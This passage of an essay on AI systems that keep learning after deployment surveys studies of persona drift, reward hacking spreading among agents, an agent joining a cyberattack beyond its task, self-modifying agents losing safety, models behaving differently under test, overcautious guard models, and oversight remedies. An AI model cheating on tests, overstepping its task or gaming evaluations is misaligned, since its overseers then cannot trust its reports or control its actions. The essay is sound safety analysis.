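A model's personality can also shift. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of three open models that measures how closely they are acting as the helpful assistant their developers intended. In simulated conversations of up to 15 exchanges, the models stayed near that character when they helped with code or writing. They moved away from it when users were distressed or wanted to discuss the AI's own nature, and were then more likely to give harmful answers. In one conversation, a model eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

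The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model stood on this scale, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had just moved. In a random walk, by contrast, each position would depend on the one before. These results suggest that many of the shifts would reverse if the conversation returned to ordinary work. Keeping the internal activity within its normal range as the model ran cut harmful responses to requests to play a dangerous character by nearly 60%, with no loss of ability on the study's tests.

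*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, in conversations with no human participant, a model moves towards whatever character its training reinforced most.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The largest experiments on models with fixed weights studied teams of agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. Agents were told to report a faulty test and forbidden to write code just to pass it. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The results varied greatly depending on what the agents had seen.

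| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Seeing only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| Seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |
| Starting a new problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| Starting a new problem in the same conversation, without having seen one | 32% |
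| A fresh agent starting a new problem with notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% |
| A fresh agent starting a new problem with notes from an agent that had not | 32% |

Vaid then connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Over the next rounds the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30%, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without. Exposure clearly caused much of the cheating, because in the smaller experiments Vaid changed only what agents saw. But the gap in the networks might also partly reflect some problems being more tempting than others.

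An accepted cheat gives an agent a working method and a sign that the method is allowed. Both seem to matter. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Most agents still used the method, so it is uncertain how much their values changed. Some may have been willing to cheat all along and lacked only a way to do it.

The habit was also less persistent than a reader might infer from the 94%. It carried over strongly within a conversation but hardly at all through notes, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Behaviour also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted.

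Shared files can nevertheless spread a bad habit quickly. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, Business Standard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked their proofs. The program put that agent's false proofs into a shared library, where other agents studied the trick, wrote it down in their own reference files and used it on other problems. Some agents warned the others, filed complaints and proposed repairs.

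Similar things have happened outside the laboratory. Redwood Research quotes the reasoning of an AI agent involved in a 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended task, but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing it. Redwood suggests that training models to work under other agents may have taught them to copy their peers. The Cooperative AI Foundation is more cautious. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, it argues that agents were unlikely to find the message board where others shared such methods unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have justified a decision they had nearly made.

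Ideas and goals can spread too, though not easily. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six coding agents a cause and told it to convert the other five. A separate model had revised the wording over many rounds to help the cause spread. The researchers counted an agent as converted only if it clearly advocated the cause in its own memory file. A love of whales spread widely among agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which started a whale project in place of some of their assigned work. The belief that AI should dominate people spread among agents based on Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, but not among those based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

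In general, harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, few ideas got past a single intermediary, and a short warning in an agent's instructions almost completely protected it. These results are some evidence against Mallen's fear that dangerous values will spread best, at least among current models. But Mallen was concerned with agents that want influence for their own reasons, whereas these agents were following a script.

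### Agents that edit their own notes and tools

Ordinary tasks can be enough to make an agent drift. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests a personal assistant that works with the email, calendar, health records and bank details of a fictional person. As it does a series of tasks, the assistant is allowed to improve its own instructions, its tools, or the way it handles memory. *SEABench* then stops the changes and compares the agent with an identical one that never made any. The changes raised the share of later tasks the agent completed from 35.7% to 47.2%, but they also made it less careful. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if asked to, when it should have removed them by default.

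The changed agents failed 43.9% of the final safety tests and the unchanged ones failed none, but this greatly exaggerates the difference because the researchers had searched for tests that would separate the two. Across all the tests tried in the search, the changed agents failed 32% and the unchanged ones 24%. This comparison is fairer, but it still doesn't show how common failures are in normal use, because the search was looking for them.

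Drift from notes can last. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents in a simulated household stored memories only of harmless tasks, but they soon became more willing to carry out harmful requests, and none returned to its original level of safety. Their safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. By contrast, Vaid's agents passed on very little through their notes, so the effect must depend heavily on what the notes contain and how the agent uses them.

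Some of the damage comes from memories that are irrelevant to the task. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents such facts from a user's personal life. These pulled the agents towards worse tool settings at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The models could have ignored them, because each memory made clear which part of the user's life it came from.

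Summarising adds another source of error. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the strength of a preference can change as an agent repeatedly condenses its notes. "The host liked this cut with fewer zooms" might become "the host dislikes zooms", and eventually "never zoom", without any single summary being badly wrong. The entropy argument fits this case fairly well, except that summaries probably lose qualifications more often than they gain them. Occasionally rewriting the summary from the full record would limit the problem.

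### The two routes side by side

Few studies have looked at both kinds of learning. The broadest, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), tested agents that improved themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

Models that learned in their weights, by inventing coding problems and training on their own solutions, became less safe on every test, although the training material contained nothing openly harmful. In two models that the researchers checked every ten steps, the decline was gradual. Another agent, trained to use a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided fraudulent websites.

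A coding agent with fixed weights refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code, but only 54.4% after three rounds of summarising its past work into memory. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then gave a refund it should have denied and received a high rating. By round 60 it had concluded that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety had fallen sharply. Memory can therefore turn one misleading experience into a general policy, while small weight updates tend to dilute each experience's influence.

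These results show that either route can cause large changes, but not which causes larger ones, because Shao and colleagues used different models and mostly different tests for each. Simple remedies helped in both cases but did not restore the original behaviour. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%.

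*Membrane* (2026) makes a closer comparison, though of a narrower system, the guard, which is a small model that decides whether a request to an agent is an attack. A guard can learn about a new attack by storing a description of it or by further training. After training, guards based on one small Qwen model refused 52.5% of the plainly harmless requests in a standard test. Meta's guard model, LlamaGuard-3, went from refusing 18.7% of requests to 85.1% in a harder test of excessive caution. In the main experiment, it wrongly refused about three times as many ordinary requests as the guard that used memory.

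This is because a stored description affects only requests similar enough to bring it up, whereas training on a few attacks makes the guard more suspicious of everything. *Membrane* introduces the memory system, so its researchers had a reason to want this result, and the trained guards sometimes did at least as well at catching attacks. More careful training, such as updating only a few hundred memory slots, might also have done less damage. But the difference in how widely the two methods change behaviour seems real, and it probably applies to other lessons. For example, a note about one guest matters when that guest returns, while a weight update about the guest might change how the editor treats everyone.

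### Reading and removing a bad lesson

What an employer can do about drift depends on where the system keeps the lesson.

| Where the lesson is | What it can affect | Can people read it? | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The current session | Yes | Start a new session |
| Notes file | Every agent that loads the file | Yes | Delete the line |
| Tool the agent wrote | Every task that uses the tool | Yes, but the fault may show only in use | Restore the old version |
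| Private layers on shared weights | One customer's work | No | Remove or retrain the layers |
| Shared weights | Every user | No | Return to an earlier version |

Written lessons are easier to oversee than weight updates only if someone checks them. Das and colleagues tested an automatic monitor that looked for signs of trouble in an agent's written reasoning. It caught 90.0% of the harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions and 88.9% when it had changed its memory, but only 54.8% when it had changed its tools, because a faulty tool can do harm while the agent's reasoning looks sensible. The monitor also wrongly flagged 9.7% of safe cases, and the test covered a single model. Still, nobody can inspect a weight update in a comparable way.

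It is easy to undo everything a system has learned, whether in its weights or from notes. A company can restore the old weights or empty the notes file. In Shao and colleagues' tests of customer service, sales, medicine and finance, every model was completely safe without its memories. But either reset erases months of useful learning along with the fault.

Removing only the bad lesson is much easier with notes, if someone can find it. A harmful rule may be spread over several notes that each look reasonable, or the agent may already have built it into a tool or passed it to colleagues. With weights, the usual method is more training, but the insecure-code experiments show that a fault can still appear in unusual situations afterwards. Liu and colleagues' method of subtracting an update would restore the earlier model exactly, but it would also remove everything else learned in that update.

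One advantage of weight updates is that they let a company correct a fault for everyone. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that if an agent behaves badly in a situation its developer didn't foresee, the developer could quickly train it to do better, which might be more reliable than adding another instruction. Nobody knows yet whether methods that teach skills efficiently will teach values equally well.

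Behaviour learned from notes can also end up in a model's weights. Patel's version of self-distillation would train in any bad habit that the model had picked up during a long session. Companies that train new models on customers' sessions run the same risk, though the habit would take longer to reach the weights. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that gets into a training set would cause lasting misalignment, but the emergent-misalignment experiments suggest that it could. A firm might delete a bad line from its editor's notes in October and find the same habit in the model it receives in December.

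## How urgent is drift as a safety problem on each view?

How urgent drift is depends on when systems that keep learning come into wide use, how much harm they could do if they drifted, and how long remedies take to develop. Whether continual learning is necessary mainly affects when such systems spread. If transformative AI requires it, systems that learn after deployment will be in wide use by the time AI transforms the economy. If it doesn't, they might come later or not at all, or they might come just as soon because they are profitable.

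Necessity has some bearing on harm too. On the strict reading, the first AI that could do most jobs would also be one that changed as it did them. But necessity tells us almost nothing about how long the remedies take. A simple sum shows why that matters:

latest safe start = date of wide use − time the remedies take

If the first clear sign of such systems appears one year before wide use and the remedies take four years, people have to start work three years before they see the sign.

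### Test results that expire

At present, a developer tests a model, publishes the results in a model card, and releases that same model. The AI researcher Stephanie Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, compares these cards to nutrition labels. Both the tests and the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to behave well cost too much to repeat every time a model changes. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 500 × 1,440 = 720,000 new versions a day.

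The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), by Fazl Barez, describes an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware when testers ask. After release, it learns about software flaws from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It also learns that users who object to a refusal are usually honest, so it refuses less often. It might also learn to recognise the formal phrasing of tests and behave more cautiously during them. The testers' report then no longer describes the model people are using, even though nobody has attacked it.

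Barez describes such a report as having a half-life. As an illustration, if each daily update had a 1% chance of making a given test result wrong, the chance that the result still held after n days would be 0.99ⁿ, which is 74% after 30 days, 50% after 69 and 40% after 90. Nobody has measured the real rate, which probably varies widely between kinds of behaviour, but an inspector would need an estimate of it to decide how often to retest.

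Frequent testing can spoil the tests, because a system that learns from everything it does may learn to pass them. Testers can reduce this problem by switching off learning in a copy and testing that, as Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose. They accept that nobody can fully test every update of a system that learns separately for each user. They would instead study where its learning tends to lead:

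1. Before release, testers put copies of the system through long runs of work. They script some of the runs, use simulated users in others, and let the system choose its own next task in the rest.
2. At intervals they pause the learning and measure what the copy can do and how it tends to behave.
3. They use the records to train a monitor that forecasts how a system in a given state will change.
4. After release, the monitor watches for systems that are heading somewhere dangerous.

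The forecasts might fail in the way that long-range weather forecasts do. If two copies of a system differ slightly and each update multiplies the difference by 1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold after 1,000 updates. If each update multiplies it by 0.99, it almost vanishes. Systems might also settle into several different patterns of behaviour, only some of which appear in trial runs. One pair of diverging copies is enough to show that forecasting fails, but no number of well-behaved runs can show that it always works. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to prefer ways of learning that shrink such differences, and to add circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when the forecasts become unreliable. Nobody has yet shown that these proposals work for a general-purpose system.

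The testing problem is milder for agents that learn from notes, since emptying the notes file restores the tested model. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends testing whole histories of use, with different memory settings, pauses between sessions and orders of events, because these can change what a fixed model does. But testers can't easily invent realistic histories before release. After six months, for example, an editor's notes would record decisions that led to complaints, which led to new rules.

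### Laws written for finished products

Legislators writing AI rules have mostly made the same assumption as the testers. Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use training compute to single out some models, as a rough measure of what they can do. That measure becomes less accurate if models gain abilities in use. An audit before release might find that a model is little help in making a biological weapon, but a university laboratory might later teach it the relevant skills by accident.

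Liability also becomes harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually makes it discriminate again. The agent may not understand the change they caused, and the developer, who understands such changes, no longer controls them. Some lawyers would rather regulate AI companies' general conduct than individual models, but this approach also becomes less effective if the important changes happen in customers' hands. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, perhaps of each customer's copy, which would raise serious privacy concerns. He also acknowledges that continual learning may never happen, or may amount to little more than better memory.

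These legal problems are worst for private copies. When a company trains one shared model on everyone's use, as Cursor does, it keeps both the expertise and the control, so it is clear who is legally responsible. Shared updates will probably spread first, so expiring tests are a more pressing problem than liability.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Patel argued that governments should not lock in a safety regime now. Most proposals focus on the point between training and release, which he expects to lose its meaning once a model updates every day. If governments want to check AI companies, he would have governments inspect the companies for risks every month or quarter.

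This is a good argument against tying rules to a release date, but a much weaker one against making rules now. A requirement for quarterly inspections is itself a rule, and it would also work for fixed models, including those a company uses internally before release. Its main weakness is the interval between inspections. Even with monthly inspections, a company that updates its model every five hours could release 144 versions between them, so inspectors would have to examine how the company tests its own updates as well as the current version.

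### Remedies that exist and remedies that don't

The most readily available remedy is to require every update to pass a test before it reaches users. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends keeping a growing collection of past failures, checking each update against it, releasing the update to a few users first, and automatically restoring the old version if something goes wrong. It recommends this for changes to prompts, memory and tools as well as weights. Because these checks slow improvement, it suggests making them stricter for agents that can do more damage. Cursor already does part of this. Such checks mostly catch faults that have been seen before, so they might miss a slow change in how the editor handles caveats.

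Some checks can keep up with a changing system using fewer resources. Chan suggests small programs that monitor a model's outputs or internal activity as it runs, and tests that check only whether two answers match. For example, a self-driving car should obey the traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws change between 2025 and 2030. The video editor should treat a guest's caveat the same way whether the guest is famous or unknown, however the house style changes. Researchers have not yet applied these methods to continual learning, and Chan doubts that they would be enough.

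Another remedy is to keep what the system learns in readable text. Part of the explanation in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is that the developer currently acts last and can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. A system that learns in use could pick up that material later, and an attacker could supply it in pieces that each look harmless. If the system stores its lessons as text, a filter can check what it has kept as well as what it has seen. Good records would also help an honest agent explain what it did months ago. Companies can adopt this remedy now, but only for work that doesn't require learning in the weights, so its value depends on whether transformative AI needs that kind of learning.

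Barez proposes three safeguards for weight updates: limits on how far a model may move from its tested version, detailed logs of what it learned, and separate parts for safety behaviour and new lessons. The limits need a measure of distance that tracks behaviour, since a small change in the weights can have large effects. He hopes researchers will find the mechanisms inside a model that make it refuse harmful requests. A developer could then check, for example, 50 internal features after every batch of updates, and might see them decay before the model's behaviour changed. Current methods for looking inside models describe a fixed network, and tracking one that keeps learning is an unsolved research problem.

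Mathematical guarantees are further away. *SafeAdapt* (2026) describes an update method that provably keeps an agent safe on its old task while it learns a new one, but tests it only in toy games. In one game, where the agent has to cross a frozen lake, agents that used a standard method for limiting forgetting sometimes took unsafe paths on the old task after learning the new one. This suggests that solving catastrophic forgetting might not automatically preserve safety training.

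Character training would also have to become sturdier. Patel said in August that nearly all alignment methods try to make a fixed set of weights behave well, and that he knew of little research on keeping a constantly updated model from becoming deceptive. Users might also plant hidden triggers in a model that combines what it learns from all of them. Patel compared the problem to raising children, who will meet strange ideologies after leaving home and need enough common sense to resist them. Chan has a similar hope, based on the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web in which experience changes the outer parts easily and the core only with great difficulty. A network might already have such a core, or researchers might be able to build one, but they would still have to put the right values in it. Sturdier character training seems the most valuable of the slow remedies because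 it would also help with fixed models.

### Four cases

The table applies the calculation from the start of this section to four views, using illustrative numbers. It assumes that test gates, logs and readable notes take one year to put in place properly, and that sturdier character training and ways to track changes inside a model take four years. The dates in Patel's and Kokotajlo's rows are their own, but the other dates and all the warning times are guesses.

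| View | Wide use | Latest start for one-year remedies | Latest start for four-year remedies | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary and distant (Patel in 2025) | 2032 | 2031 | 2028 | 2 to 3 years |
| Necessary and near (Douglas) | End of 2027 | End of 2026 | End of 2023 | 1 year or less |
| Unnecessary but profitable | 2029 | 2028 | 2025 | 2 years or more |
| Solved suddenly by automated research (Kokotajlo) | End of 2028 | End of 2027 | End of 2024 | A few months |

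On these numbers, slow remedies started today would be ready in time only on Patel's old view. If they took two years instead of four, they would also be ready in time for the profitable case and just in time for Kokotajlo's.

**Necessary and distant.** In June 2025 Patel expected "lots of heads up", because companies would release a broken early version of continual learning before one that worked. Someone with this view can fund basic research now, such as research on learning methods whose effects people can predict, and wait to see which designs companies adopt before writing detailed rules. But a median date of 2032 leaves a real chance of an earlier date. If that chance were 15% by the end of 2028, waiting until 2028 to start would mean being unprepared in about one case in seven. Patel himself thought it sensible to prepare for misaligned superintelligence in 2028.

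On this view, the eventual harm would also be unusually large. Patel expected copies of one AI to learn every job in the economy and pool their lessons, which might turn it into a superintelligence quite quickly without any further invention. People would get useful practice with updates from a clumsy early version, but they wouldn't learn from it how the superintelligence would behave.

**Necessary and near.** Douglas's forecast for 2026 had some support from Amodei, who said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", as Transformer reports. Someone might reasonably think the forecast was only a year or so early. They should put most of their effort into measures that need no new science, namely test gates, gradual release, logs and a reliable way to restore old versions. They should also try to keep the first continually learning systems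 out of work where mistakes are hard to notice or undo. They might have only months of warning rather than a year, because a company whose model learns mainly from use would fall behind its competitors by delaying release.

**Unnecessary but profitable.** This case has already begun with Cursor's Composer, so there is plenty of warning for anyone who looks. The early harm should be modest, because programmers notice many mistakes and capable models with fixed weights can help check the work. The danger is that updating models after deployment spreads from coding to medicine or finance one product at a time, with no single event that prompts anyone to check whether the remedies are ready. The most useful work now is to measure drift in systems already in use and to decide what evidence a company should provide before it moves to riskier uses. Patel expects AI systems to become more varied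 as they learn from different experiences. A fault would then be less likely to affect them all, but testing one would also reveal less about the others.

**Solved suddenly by automated research.** Kokotajlo's view gives the least warning, and much of that warning would be hidden inside companies. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Patel told the economist Tyler Cowen about someone at Anthropic who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months, based on evidence the person could not discuss. A month later, Patel said that AI as good as the best human researchers was possibly only a couple of months away, according to Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*.

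The first strong learners might also stay inside those companies. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it plausible that developers would use agents with unrestricted updates for their hardest research and sell customers only tested snapshots. Customers would then be fairly safe from drift, but the most dangerous system would drift inside the company, where inspections of released products would not detect it. So the work to do now is to arrange outside access to companies' internal systems and get companies to commit in advance to spending part of their automated research on remedies.

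Automated researchers could shorten the time those remedies take. If they worked five times as fast as people, four years of work would take them about ten months. But long trials in real use would still take just as long, and people would have to trust AI researchers that might themselves have drifted.

The last two cases have similar dates, even though one of them doesn't assume that continual learning is necessary. The urgency of drift therefore depends more on when companies adopt weight updates than on whether they have to.

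### Doing without weight updates

In February 2026 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Amodei how fixed an AI's alignment could be when millions of agents were interacting with one another, especially once they learned continuously. Amodei answered that today's agents have fixed weights, so their alignment is constant. They meet a huge number of situations and many things could go wrong, but it is like dealing with the same person each time, which he said had made the problem easier. He said continual learning would bring new alignment problems. He also doubted that it was needed, so he wondered whether the world might make AI safe partly by not using it. He was sceptical that countries would agree to such a limit, but thought the idea "at least doesn't seem dead on arrival".

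Amodei's comparison with a single person is right about the weights but too reassuring about the whole system, since notes and other agents can change what a fixed model does. A ban on weight updates would not prevent that kind of drift, but it would preserve a tested version that a company could always return to.

How much we would lose by banning weight updates depends on how necessary they are. If most jobs were like the tasks in the Apple study, the ban would sacrifice about a tenth of the benefit of experience, which seems a small loss in exchange for constant weights. If Patel is right that AI can't hold most jobs without such updates, the ban would forfeit most of the economic value of transformative AI. If Byrnes is right, it would also rule out AI that builds new sciences by itself. A society might accept those losses for a few years to gain time for research, but that would be a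 very different decision from the one Amodei had in mind.

The same facts determine whether competitors would comply. A company that broke the ban would gain little if notes worked nearly as well as updates, and an enormous amount if updates were the only way to automate whole jobs. An agreement would therefore be most stable if continual learning were unnecessary. Even then, companies would have a reason to break it, because they also want updates to attract and keep customers. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that developers of open models will release agents with unrestricted updates once the methods are widespread. If those agents were much more capable, companies that had complied with the ban might break it too.

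The rule would also be difficult to draft. Nobody proposes to ban new versions, and developers already train those partly on customers' work. The difference between a new model every ten weeks and an update every five hours is a matter of degree, so a workable rule would probably require a full set of tests before each change of weights, and perhaps a minimum interval between changes. An inspector could fairly easily detect any difference between a model's file and the approved one, but would also need to know that the company was actually running the inspected file, including on the computers it uses for its own research.

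A voluntary version is more realistic in the near term. A company could store what its model learns from each customer as text notes, update the shared model only through tested releases, and apply the same policy internally. It gives up little if notes are good enough. Otherwise, it will learn roughly how much weight updates are worth from the sales it loses, and can then decide whether the remedies are ready.

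### Misbehaviour without drift

There is a good case that drift should not be the priority. Patel told Cowen that he feared AI systems as willing to falsify evidence, fool people and attack institutions as today's are, but far more numerous and intelligent. Leading models have fixed weights, so most of this behaviour must come from their training or the situations people put them in, rather than from drift. If developers can't make a model with fixed weights behave well, they are unlikely to manage it with one that keeps learning.

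Suppose that a model has a probability p of being dangerous at release, and that a safe one has a probability q of drifting into danger later. The total risk is

p + (1 − p) × q

With illustrative values of 20% for p and 5% for q, the total is 24%. Eliminating drift would remove 4 percentage points, while halving the faults present at release would remove 9.5. Drift would become the larger problem only if developers got much better at the original training or if systems began to change much more than they do now.

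The calculation compares the sizes of the problems, though, not how much another year of work on each would achieve. Many researchers already study how to make fixed models behave, while Patel found hardly any working on models that change constantly. The two problems also interact. With continual learning, an agent that cheated once and got away with it would keep the lesson, so faults that are now occasional could become habits. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) makes the related point that approval of a self-modifying system's present behaviour doesn't extend to whatever its next modification produces.

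Much of the work helps with both problems. Character training that survived thousands of updates would probably also make a fixed model harder to corrupt with a long conversation. Regular inspections can catch a model that was dangerous from the start, and tests with long histories can reveal faults in agents that learn only from notes. A safety team with limited staff could reasonably begin with this shared work and assign a smaller group to work that is useful only for weight updates, such as forecasting their long-term effects. Someone who shares Douglas's or Kokotajlo's timelines would want that group to start now.
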